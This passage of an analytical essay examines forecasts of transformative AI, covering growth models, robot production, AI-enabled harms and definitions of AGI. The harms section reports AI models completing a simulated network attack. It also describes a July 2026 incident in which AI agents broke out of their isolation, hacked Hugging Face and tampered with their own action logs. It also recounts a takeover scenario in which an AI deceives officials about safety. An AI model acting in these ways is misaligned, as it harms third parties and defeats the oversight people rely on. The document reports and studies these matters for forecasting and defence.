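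If automated researchers designed a robot nurse, most of the income would come from nursing, and statisticians would credit the growth to broad automation even though it depended on the research. Erdil and Barnett would still be right about where the value lay. Critics of their article also argue that GDP is a poor measure of some results. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than its sales revenue, and research on chips or weapons could shift power between countries while adding little to consumption.

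Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. In an economy growing at 2 per cent, that would more than double the rate. They are therefore mainly arguing about which use of AI will be worth most, while the critical-capability view requires only that one use be enough to make AI transformative. They are much more doubtful about automating AI research alone, because they expect a shortage of chips for experiments to end any acceleration early.

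### Would most other jobs go first?

Erdil and Barnett also dispute the order in which AI will take over jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that an AI that could do the whole job could also do most routine jobs, so several waves of automation would have disrupted the labour market before research was fully automated.

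This is good evidence that medical research will be automated late, but weak evidence about AI research, which doesn't require tissue samples. Critics also give reasons why AI research might be automated early even compared with other desk jobs. One is that AI researchers earn so much that companies would replace them with AI even if it was expensive to run. Another is that research depends on the best ideas, whereas surgery depends on avoiding mistakes. A system could be a valuable researcher if one in ten of its ideas was brilliant and the rest were useless, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in surgery.

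So far, AI research seems to be further along in automation than most other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. At Anthropic, AI was leading about a quarter of research and development by August. Erdil and Barnett predict the opposite order, but for full automation, which is still some way off. Anthropic also adopts its own products faster than a bank or a hospital would, so some of the gap reflects how quickly firms adopt AI rather than what it can do.

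### When narrow abilities race ahead

Suppose that AI research does come first. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could then accelerate without the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Their condition for broad abilities to accelerate too is

strength of the research loop + change in pass-through > 1

The first term measures how strongly better software speeds up further improvements in software. If this term is above 1, those improvements accelerate. Pass-through is the percentage by which broad abilities rise when software becomes 1 per cent more efficient. It may shrink as software improves, which would make the second term negative.

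Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so that each doubling of software efficiency makes the next gains come about 15 per cent faster. If pass-through shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling, the second term is about −0.15. The sum is 1.05, so broad abilities also accelerate slightly. If pass-through shrinks by 20 per cent, the second term is −0.32 and the sum is 0.88. AI research would then keep speeding up while progress in everything else slowed.

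Nobody has measured pass-through to broad abilities. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the second term is close to zero for ability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, because scores have risen steadily with computing power. But benchmarks need answers that someone can mark, so the index could keep rising while AI made little progress at work that is hard to mark, such as managing a hospital ward.

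Cunningham and colleagues expect that if narrow abilities improved much faster than others, AI would solve old problems in mathematics and perhaps find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Narrow progress would still affect the economy, because easily checked work includes most programming. But the effect might be small, since Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that even infinitely productive software would raise US GDP by only 1 or 2 per cent.

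The fourth premise therefore depends on narrow progress spreading to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. AI could then learn a new job much as a new employee does.

### Learning without practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automated researchers could find such a method from inside a data centre. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most jobs lack material to practise on. Programmers have left an enormous record of the work itself, because code is text. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

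He considers three ways round the problem:

- **Learning from less data.** This doesn't help if there is no record of the task at all. Reed gives the example of choosing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army.
- **Simulation.** Automated researchers would have to know how real customers, patients or opponents behave in order to simulate them. Without that, they might only get better at the simulation. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.
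- **Learning on the job.** Reed accepts that this might work in principle, but doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to try it on.

His third reply is the weakest. A company could train a system on mathematics and programming, then test how quickly it learned chemistry or a commercial board game. Success would be some evidence that the method would work for nursing, though not proof. People also show that a mind can learn a new job from months of practice, without millions of recorded examples.

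The argument as a whole applies most strongly to an AI that improves in isolation, but AI companies sell their systems to customers and can learn from the results if the customers agree to share the data. Reed expects them to do this industry by industry, and perhaps to take over whole lines of business to get the data. He doesn't claim that broad superhuman ability is impossible. If he is right, faster AI research would reach other work only as fast as firms adopted AI, which would take years rather than weeks.

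### Robots in 2026

Physical work is the hardest case because AI needs both the skill and a machine to do it with. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks an AI that could do every remote job would also have the skill, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. Remote-controlled machines have done delicate work, such as handling radioactive material, since the late 1940s, so Binder concludes that the missing part has been a competent controller. His argument assumes AI that can do all cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that.

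Research on household robots suggests that the controller is still the problem. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in 50 simulated home layouts based on a real home. Some tests gave explicit instructions, such as hanging up a hat. Others required the robot to work out what needed doing before guests arrived, or to recover after knocking something over. Models trained specifically to move a robot's arms could handle objects, but struggled to find tasks on their own or infer what a user wanted.

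Performance improved substantially when a general-purpose coding agent directed the robot. In most set-ups the agent was Codex running GPT-6 Astra, which planned the work, wrote programs to move the robot and checked the results. It did particularly well when it could choose between its own code and a model trained on robot movements. In another set-up, the agent's performance rose as it kept and refined its own control tools over ten rounds.

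In these results, skill at programming made robots better at housework, which is a small example of the spillover that the fourth premise requires. But Mao and colleagues gave the agent basic control functions, and people first steered a robot through the tasks in a real home to produce the original training examples. Performance also fell when the team moved from simulation to a real home, although the ranking of the systems stayed broadly the same. A failure rate that is only a nuisance when a robot carries coffee cups at home would rule it out for lifting patients.

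### Factories, trials and permits

Even perfect robot-control software would need millions of robots to run on. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots couldn't do much useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing.

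Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would first have to build factories, which takes 6 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. If robot makers bought the entire current supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Given both limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

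A robot that worked around the clock could replace about four people on 40-hour weeks. Ten million robots would do the work of some 40 million people, or 4 per cent of a billion physical workers. If output then doubled every year, robots would match a billion full-time workers in early 2035, about seven years after demand surged. Denain and Rivière optimistically assume that robots never stop for repairs, but they also leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up growth in the later years.

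Binder's estimate centres on that omitted loop. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it also manufactured its own workers. Such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Existing economies grow more slowly largely because new factories need people to staff them.

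The first doubling would take longer, because the economy would start with very few robots and a shortage of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives the same 20-fold limit under the minimum rule, again on the doubtful assumption that displaced workers can do whatever tasks remain.

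Experiments add delays that robots can't remove. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for design and eight for trials. If AI did the design instantly, the drug would still take eight years. A company with better AI could run a hundred trials at once and end up with many more drugs, but the first patients would wait almost as long as before. AI could shorten the trials only if it predicted the results well enough for regulators to accept smaller or shorter ones. These delays matter less for factory robots, whose makers can see within minutes whether a part fits.

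Getting permission could take longer than any of these steps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Binder replies that regulation would slow an industrial expansion but not stop it, because a state or country that allowed the robots would become so much richer than one that refused. In its introduction to an interview with him, Forethought describes doubling roughly every year as possible even under heavy regulation. Such competition puts strong pressure on factories, which can move abroad, but much less on hospitals and schools, because their patients and pupils mostly stay where they are.

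### How long a lag would separate the two views

If the critical-capability view is right, these estimates give a rough idea of how soon growth should respond once machines do all of AI research.

| Stage | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress becomes ten times as fast | About 17 months | Chan and colleagues' returns to research hold |
| AI learns the rest of cognitive work | Unknown | Depends on spillovers and practice in real jobs |
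| New robot factories open | 6 to 12 months in China, 2 years or more in most Western countries | Money and demand are no obstacle |
| Humanoid output reaches millions a year | About 3 years after demand surges | People still run the factories |
| Electricity generation doubles | About 4 years after AI masters cognitive work | Investors move quickly |

The stages overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their lengths. If AI mastered all cognitive work by the end of the first stage, electricity generation would double about five and a half years after AI research was automated. At a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, it would rise by only about 11 per cent over the same period. But the growth figures could look ordinary for the first two or three years, while firms were still building factories, so slow growth in those years would not be evidence against the critical-capability view.

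A lag of up to about six years would not show which view was right. A proponent of the weakest-link view could say that growth waited for the last tasks, as predicted, and that automated researchers got through them quickly. Both claims would be true, and people relying on either one would have expected much the same history.

The histories become clearly different after around ten years. That allows 17 months for AI progress to speed up, about seven years for robots to match a billion workers, and a little time for slow adoption. If growth were still near 2 per cent a decade after machines had taken over AI research, automating that research would evidently not have been enough to raise growth. The lag could still be far longer than ten years, since even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation takes about 40 years to reach explosive growth.

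Political refusal to allow AI could produce the same ten years of slow growth, however capable the AI was. Comparing countries would help to show whether politics or the technology was limiting growth. If a country that allowed robots in its factories and hospitals grew no faster than one that banned them, the limit would probably be the technology.

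## Harms that need only a few capabilities

Even if economic growth stayed ordinary for years after machines took over AI research, those years could still be dangerous. Charles Jones's essay in the summer 2026 issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives uses weak links to explain why AI's benefits may be slow to arrive and why its dangers may not be. Because production needs every link, breaking one can be enough to stop it. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that the benefits "arrive slowly" but that harms "can come quickly".

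### What a broken link costs

Jones and Tonetti's rule for combining tasks has the same asymmetry. The table applies it to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, and shows how total output would change if the amount of software rose or fell and nothing else changed.

| Amount of software | Change in output, σ = 0.3 | Change in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +0.9% | +2.0% |
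| Ten times as much | +0.9% | +1.8% |
| Half as much | −3.3% | −2.0% |
| A tenth as much | −51% | −15% |
| A hundredth as much | −95% | −66% |

At the lower elasticity of substitution (σ), the gains are smaller and the losses are larger. So anyone who expects weak links to greatly slow growth should also expect sabotage to cause very large losses.

These losses are for the whole economy, though. An attacker who disables one bank removes only a small share of the country's software, and the bank's customers can switch to another. To destroy nine tenths of all software, the attacker would need thousands of successful attacks or a flaw in something that nearly every firm uses. Jones's asymmetry is therefore strongest where many firms depend on one supplier, as chipmakers do on ASML.

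The damage must also last. If output halved for a week, the country would lose about 1 per cent of a year's production, a serious loss but one it could recover from. To count as transformative on the harm yardstick, an attack would have to do damage that people couldn't repair, or that kept spreading.

Jones applies the argument mainly to people who misuse AI, such as the hacker in his essay. In his talks, he also imagines someone using a future model to design a virus deadlier than Ebola. He thinks the world has managed nuclear weapons because so few people have them, and asks what would happen if everyone did.

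Dangerous AI abilities may not stay rare for long. According to an abstract reproduced in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026), the price of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. Companies can refuse dangerous requests to their own models, but they have much less control over a model that anyone can download.

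Jones also worries that people might be unable to keep power over AI systems more capable than they are. The weak-link argument supports this worry less, because the worry is about systems with broad abilities, whereas a hacker may need only one skill.

### A network attack in 32 steps

A serious attack is also a chain of tasks, and an attacker who can't complete every task may fail. Weak links could therefore delay harms as well as benefits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence on this from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

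AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's steps but never took over the whole network. In this respect, the weakest-link view was right about Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

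Simple arithmetic shows why success can rise so suddenly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98.4 per cent to finish 6 in 10. A gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty, and with only ten attempts some of the difference between 3 and 6 may be luck. But the calculation suggests that AI could get better at attacks for a long time without completing any, and then start completing them often.

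These results support a weaker version of Jones's asymmetry. An attacker needs a whole chain of abilities, but the 32 steps all draw on related computer skills. An economy also needs people or machines that can nurse patients and wire buildings. One model can therefore have every skill an attack requires and still be unable to do most of the work that growth depends on.

Attackers can also use a less reliable system than most employers could. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance that at least one works. An attacker may therefore be able to use a system with a failure rate that no hospital could accept, provided that failed attempts don't alert the target.

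AISI's simulation was easier than a real attack would usually be. Mythos Preview started with access to a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders, and it wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence from outside a simulation. OpenAI had given about 1,200 of its agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This shows that AI agents can carry out an attack on a real company, but stealing private information from one firm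 is far from irreversible harm to society.

### Laboratory work as a bottleneck

The evidence from biology gives Jones's argument less support. Making a dangerous virus takes practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and AI can explain a procedure without being able to carry it out. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many completed the core sequence.

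With those models, practical work probably remained a bottleneck for beginners. Better advice would make little difference to an attacker who still couldn't do the work. On this evidence, weak links delay harm much more in biology than in hacking.

The trial is a limited guide to the present danger. A result that isn't statistically significant can't rule out a modest benefit, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. Trained scientists might also gain more than novices, because they already have the practical skills and may lack only some specialised knowledge. The trial has little bearing on Jones's example of a hacker who breaks into a virology laboratory, since that attack starts with computer skills.

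### Defenders can break the chain too

If an attack needs 32 steps, a defender may have to stop only one of them. If monitoring gave the defender a 5 per cent chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each step, even a model that made no mistakes would complete all 32 steps only about 19 per cent of the time. The same defence would reduce Mythos Preview's success rate in April from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent.

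Jones's asymmetry thus favours the defender once an attack is under way, but attackers can choose their targets. If a thousand companies have good monitoring and one doesn't, the attacker can go after that one, and a model that is cheap to run can search for it.

Defenders also benefit directly from better AI. AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding security flaws with recent models. But finding a flaw protects an organisation only after someone writes a fix and the organisation installs it. A hospital may have to wait to install a fix until it can safely switch off a machine, so its maintenance schedule may limit how fast it can protect itself, even if AI finds flaws instantly.

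Chan and colleagues expect this kind of delay to matter more in biology than in computing. They think cyber defences could keep pace with attacks because AI can speed up both. AI might also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. Laboratory work may make a biological attack harder to carry out, but defending against a successful one also takes a lot of physical work.

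Jones thinks these dangers justify much more spending on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure economists use to compare risks with costs, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP each year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, and the 1 per cent risk is itself an assumption. He considers a much smaller amount, about $100 billion or a third of 1 per cent of US GDP, easy to justify.

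### The point of no return

Economic growth may be a poor warning of AI's harms if they can come before its benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020, before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. His *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that forecasters should try to predict the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. This might happen when a company deploys a dangerous system, when it finishes training one, or even years earlier. These people would probably lose their influence gradually rather than in a single day.

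Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could come well before GDP accelerates. AI abilities would cause both events, but the abilities may be different, and one effect could take much longer than the other. Anyone who uses GDP to date the point of no return has to explain why the two should coincide.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the harm could come before economic growth. To transform the economy, AI must be cheap enough to replace millions of workers, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. New products take time to test and manufacture, whereas conquest can be as quick as the two years Hernán Cortés took to conquer Mexico. And a hostile AI might win without defeating every army if it persuaded officials that a faulty safety method had worked, so that nobody tried to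 stop it while they still could.

The last example may understate the difficulty. A hostile AI would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, and they could turn against it if they discovered the deception. It would have to keep up the deception until machines could do that work, which could take many years. Kokotajlo replies that the AI's position improves with time once it has neutralised its opponents, but that requires them to stay neutralised as evidence against the AI builds up.

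As a historical comparison, Kokotajlo also notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world GDP did not begin to grow really fast until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a forum copy of the essay, replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14 per cent a year. At that rate it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas typical estimates of actual growth are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

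The strongest objection comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to a later comment by Kokotajlo on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano expects developers to turn AI into useful products much faster than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy each generation of AI widely enough to speed up growth in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. GDP would therefore accelerate while AI was still too weak to cause a point of no return, giving people some warning.

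Christiano is probably right about software, which a company can update for all its customers in a day. But even unlimited software would raise GDP so little that the gain could easily go unnoticed over a few years. A larger rise would need robots, factories and power stations, which take years to build. If AI research also became self-accelerating, dangerous new models might arrive before firms had made full use of the old ones. The weak links that delay growth therefore make Kokotajlo's order of events more likely, at least for harms that need little physical work. Kokotajlo accepts that growth might accelerate first, perhaps by years.

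## Whether an arrival date can be defined

If economic growth could speed up years before or years after people lose control of AI, transformative AI has no single arrival date. Forecasters first have to choose which event to date, and most forecasts use one of three events.

| Date | Event | What a forecaster must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Last-task date | Machines take over the final task on a list | The list, and how cheap and reliable the machines must be |
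| Pivotal date | A named capability passes a threshold | The right capability and the right threshold |
| Outcome date | Growth, or some other effect, passes a threshold | The effect, its size and how long it must last |

The last-task date fits the weakest-link view, and the pivotal date fits the critical-capability view. The outcome date is neutral between the two views, but nobody can confirm it until the outcome has occurred.

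### The last task

Jones and Tonetti's estimates give a rough date for the automation of the last task in US private business. People did 67 per cent of the tasks in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023. Their share fell by about 1.7 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every 40 years. At that pace, people would still do 5 per cent of the tasks in about 2100 and 1 per cent in the 2190s. The share would never reach zero, because it falls each year by only a fraction of what is left.

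The table shows when the human share would fall to various levels. The two faster rows assume that the pace changed in 2026.

| Share of human tasks automated each year | 10% left | 5% left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the average since 1950 | 2060 | 2100 | 2190s | About 2330 |
| 4.2%, as in the computer industry | 2040 | 2057 | 2095 | 2150 |
| 18%, enough to leave about 3% after ten years | 2029 | 2033 | 2042 | 2055 |

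Making automation ten times as fast brings every date forward but doesn't remove the long delay before the last tasks are automated. Even in the bottom row, it takes 26 years to go from a tenth of tasks left to a thousandth. Two forecasters could agree about the pace and still give dates decades apart, because one meant "nearly all tasks" and the other meant "all".

The date also depends on how finely someone divides the work. On a list of 100 equally large tasks, the last one makes up 1 per cent of the work, so at the historical pace the list would be down to its last task in the 2190s. If someone split the same work into 1,000 equal tasks, that point would come in about 2330, although the economy would be the same.

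Jones and Tonetti's figures measure adoption as well as ability. They told ChatGPT to score partly automated tasks as fractions, taking into account how many producers had automated each one. A task that nine firms in ten have automated counts as roughly 90 per cent done, so a few firms that prefer their old methods can delay the date when the last task counts as fully automated. Measuring only what machines could do would give an earlier date.

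The level of reliability required can move the arrival date by more than a decade. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI does more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

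Between those two quarters, the odds of success rose from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, or by some 42 per cent a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would reach 90 per cent success in 2029, 99 per cent in 2036 and 99.9 per cent in about 2043. AI would therefore meet the standard of an employer who can accept one failure in ten more than a decade before that of an employer who can accept only one in a thousand. Two data points can't support a serious forecast, however. The projection also covers only work of "minimally sufficient" quality and leaves out physical tasks, and a stricter standard or more tasks would make the date later still.

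Under the cost standard, the date depends on wages. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task once a machine costs no more than a worker, so a rise in wages can lead them to automate it even if the machine hasn't improved. When Jones and Tonetti assume that full automation is possible, it arrives once wages are high enough to make machines cheaper than workers at every task.

The last task may never be automated, in which case it has no arrival date. Jones and Tonetti fitted a curve that compares machines with people at each task, from the easiest for machines to the hardest. They based its shape partly on data from 1950 to 2023, but accept that the data don't settle what happens at the hardest tasks. Of the three endings they simulate, only full automation includes a date when the last task is automated.

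They also assume that a task, once automated, never goes back to people. Real tasks sometimes do, for example when a shop removes its self-service tills because of theft. Anyone dating the automation of the last task would need a rule for how long machines must keep doing it.

An average for the whole economy hides large differences between industries. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines recently did about half of the tasks in retail and more than 85 per cent in computer manufacturing. If each industry continued to automate at its average pace since 1987, people's share of tasks would fall to 5 per cent by the early 2040s in computer manufacturing and by about 2160 in retail.

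Jones expects growth to accelerate once the vast majority of weak links are gone, so the weakest-link view doesn't depend on the last-task date. In the faster simulation, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. At the computer industry's historical pace, people would still be doing nearly a tenth of all tasks then. The last-task date could therefore come long after most of the economic change, but there is no way to date the loss of "the vast majority" of weak links until someone specifies a number.

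### A milestone without an acceleration

A pivotal date avoids the long tail because it concerns a single ability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts such a date for its "automated coder" milestone. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a company may choose one it can reach. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026 under a definition that allowed a lot of human help. If the definition had required agents to finish most day-long tasks alone, OpenAI could not yet have made the announcement.

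There is also a more basic problem. Whether AI research accelerates depends on how fast AI is improving, which no threshold for a single ability measures. Tadepalli's model can produce two companies that illustrate this. Suppose each has 1,000 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks is 0.5. Each time AI technology improves by 1 per cent:

- AI becomes 1.2 per cent more efficient;
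- the share of tasks that only people can do falls by 1 per cent;
- research output must rise by more than 1 per cent to speed up progress, because further improvements have become harder to find.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that AI can do | 50% | 99% |
| AI labour, in researchers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Rise in research output when AI technology improves by 1% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
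| Pace of progress | Speeding up | Slowing down |

Company A has plenty of AI labour and too few people, so each task it can hand to AI helps a great deal. Company B can hand almost every task to AI but has too little AI labour to benefit. B's progress would begin to accelerate only when its AI could do the work of 5,000 researchers. If the milestone were automating 90 per cent of research tasks, B would have reached it even though its progress was slowing, but A would not have, although its progress was accelerating.

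Both companies would eventually have a software intelligence explosion in this model, because both meet Tadepalli's long-run conditions. He defines the explosion by what happens as AI technology improves without limit, to exclude a temporary spurt. Nobody could therefore confirm an explosion from a few months of data, since a spurt that will soon fade may look the same at first. Full automation might never arrive, because AI never quite does every research task in the model.

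One option is to set the threshold on the feedback loop between AI ability and research productivity. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, for instance, the threshold is met if each additional point of AI ability raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. The day a company first passed that level would be a more meaningful pivotal date than the day AI wrote all its code. But the threshold could plausibly lie anywhere between 7 and 18 per cent, and no company has published the measurement. A company could also pass the threshold with one model and fall below it with the next.

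Mertens and colleagues give another reason to doubt that abilities will arrive on a particular day. They looked for "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, and found little evidence of them. Most progress was a "rising tide", with performance improving gradually on many tasks at once. If AI's ability to do AI research improves in the same way, the pivotal date depends mainly on what level of performance someone chooses as the threshold. Tasks with many steps are a partial exception, because a small gain at each step can quickly turn frequent failure into frequent success, as happened with the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack.

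### Waiting for the effects

An arrival date could be defined by an outcome, such as annual economic growth exceeding 5 per cent, 10 per cent or 30 per cent, the last being the threshold in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. This would not require a list of tasks or a theory about which ability matters.

The arrival date depends heavily on the threshold, even within a single simulation. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, transformative AI would arrive in the 2020s under a 5 per cent threshold, in the early 2040s under a 10 per cent threshold and later still under a 30 per cent threshold. In the slower simulation, none of these dates would fall before 2075.

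High thresholds also conflict with the original meaning of "transformative". In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year. That growth was remarkable because it continued for decades. A test that required 5 per cent growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution, the event to which Karnofsky compared transformative AI.

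If the threshold is low, the date may take decades to confirm. Suppose growth in a typical year is 2 points above or below its long-run average. The average over n years will then typically be off by 2/√n points. An economist might want a change of at least twice that error to be reasonably confident that growth has changed. A rise from 2 to 10 per cent would be obvious within a year, but a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent would take about 64 years to confirm. Even 64 years of data would not be enough to distinguish Jones and Tonetti's three possible futures, because automation speeds up in all of them for the next 75 years.

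A single year of fast growth isn't enough either. US GDP grew by about 6 per cent in 2021 because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Requiring several fast years in a row would prevent that mistake, but it would also delay the announcement until the change was well under way. That delay may be acceptable if the concern is growth, but it could defeat the purpose if the concern is harm, because Kokotajlo's point of no return might have passed before anyone noticed an effect.

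### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2025, when OpenAI had just released its o3 model and some commentators were calling it AGI. They argue that no such announcement would matter much. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone, because nobody could doubt that a nuclear bomb had exploded and its use had immediate consequences. They expect AGI to have neither an indisputable moment of arrival nor immediate consequences.

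They sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a flaw in each:

- Some definitions concern AI's impact, such as OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor think this describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system, so no laboratory test could establish it. For example, AI can't replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people.
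- Others concern how a system works inside, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't easily observe this, and developers have repeatedly built systems that pass a supposed test of it without working as people do.
- Most concern behaviour on tests. One question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, defines parity with humans by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can then optimise for the exams without making the system useful.

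Another difficulty with OpenAI's phrase is that "most" depends on how one counts, as Jones and Tonetti's figures show. Machines already did most tasks in US private business in 1975, and they did 81 per cent of them in 2023. But capital received only 42 per cent of income in 2023, so people still did most of the work when measured by value. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated work loses value as it gets cheaper, while people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. If σ is below 1, the machines' share of economically valuable work could stay below half for a very long time, even as they took over nearly every task.

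They think AI will transform the economy, if at all, over decades, because firms must develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments must change laws. A system's effects aren't settled on the day it is released, so people could tell only in retrospect that it had been AGI. They also think different industries will get useful AI at very different times. This may be why people disagreed about whether o3 was AGI. Some may have been thinking of fields where it was already useful, and others of fields where it was not.

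This is a convincing argument against treating an announcement as the start of a new era. If OpenAI declared tomorrow that it had built AGI, hospitals would have no more nurses the next day. The argument is weaker against dating narrower events. The UK AI Security Institute could report in April 2026 that a model had completed its simulated attack for the first time, and anyone with access to the same test could check. People can act on such an operational milestone even though it doesn't show when harm will occur. OpenAI, for instance, requires stricter safeguards for models that reach its threshold for hacking ability.

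Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They doubt that AI can improve itself without limit, but they think it is possible and want early warning systems in case it can. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, so AGI could exist long before self-improvement took off, or self-improvement could take off long before AGI existed. They are therefore close to supporters of the critical-capability view on what to measure, and differ mainly on how likely an acceleration is and how quickly its effects would spread.

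They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. If people can always withhold power, reaching a capability threshold does not necessarily bring harm closer. The distinction is useful, but the hacking incident of July 2026 suggests that a sufficiently capable system may be able to take some of the power that people meant to withhold.

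According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, for several years OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI's board to end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. In April 2026, the companies reportedly replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. Contracts need dates that the parties can't dispute, and a fixed date is more reliable for this than a definition of AGI.

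### What the forecasts are forecasting

Published forecasts range from 2028 to after 2100, and much of that range comes from forecasters predicting different things. The research group AI Impacts has run large surveys that ask AI researchers about two versions of the last-task date. One is the year when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is the year when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both dates are about what is feasible, so adoption could come much later.

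Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, which is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" reminded researchers of parts of a nurse's or a judge's job that the word "task" did not.

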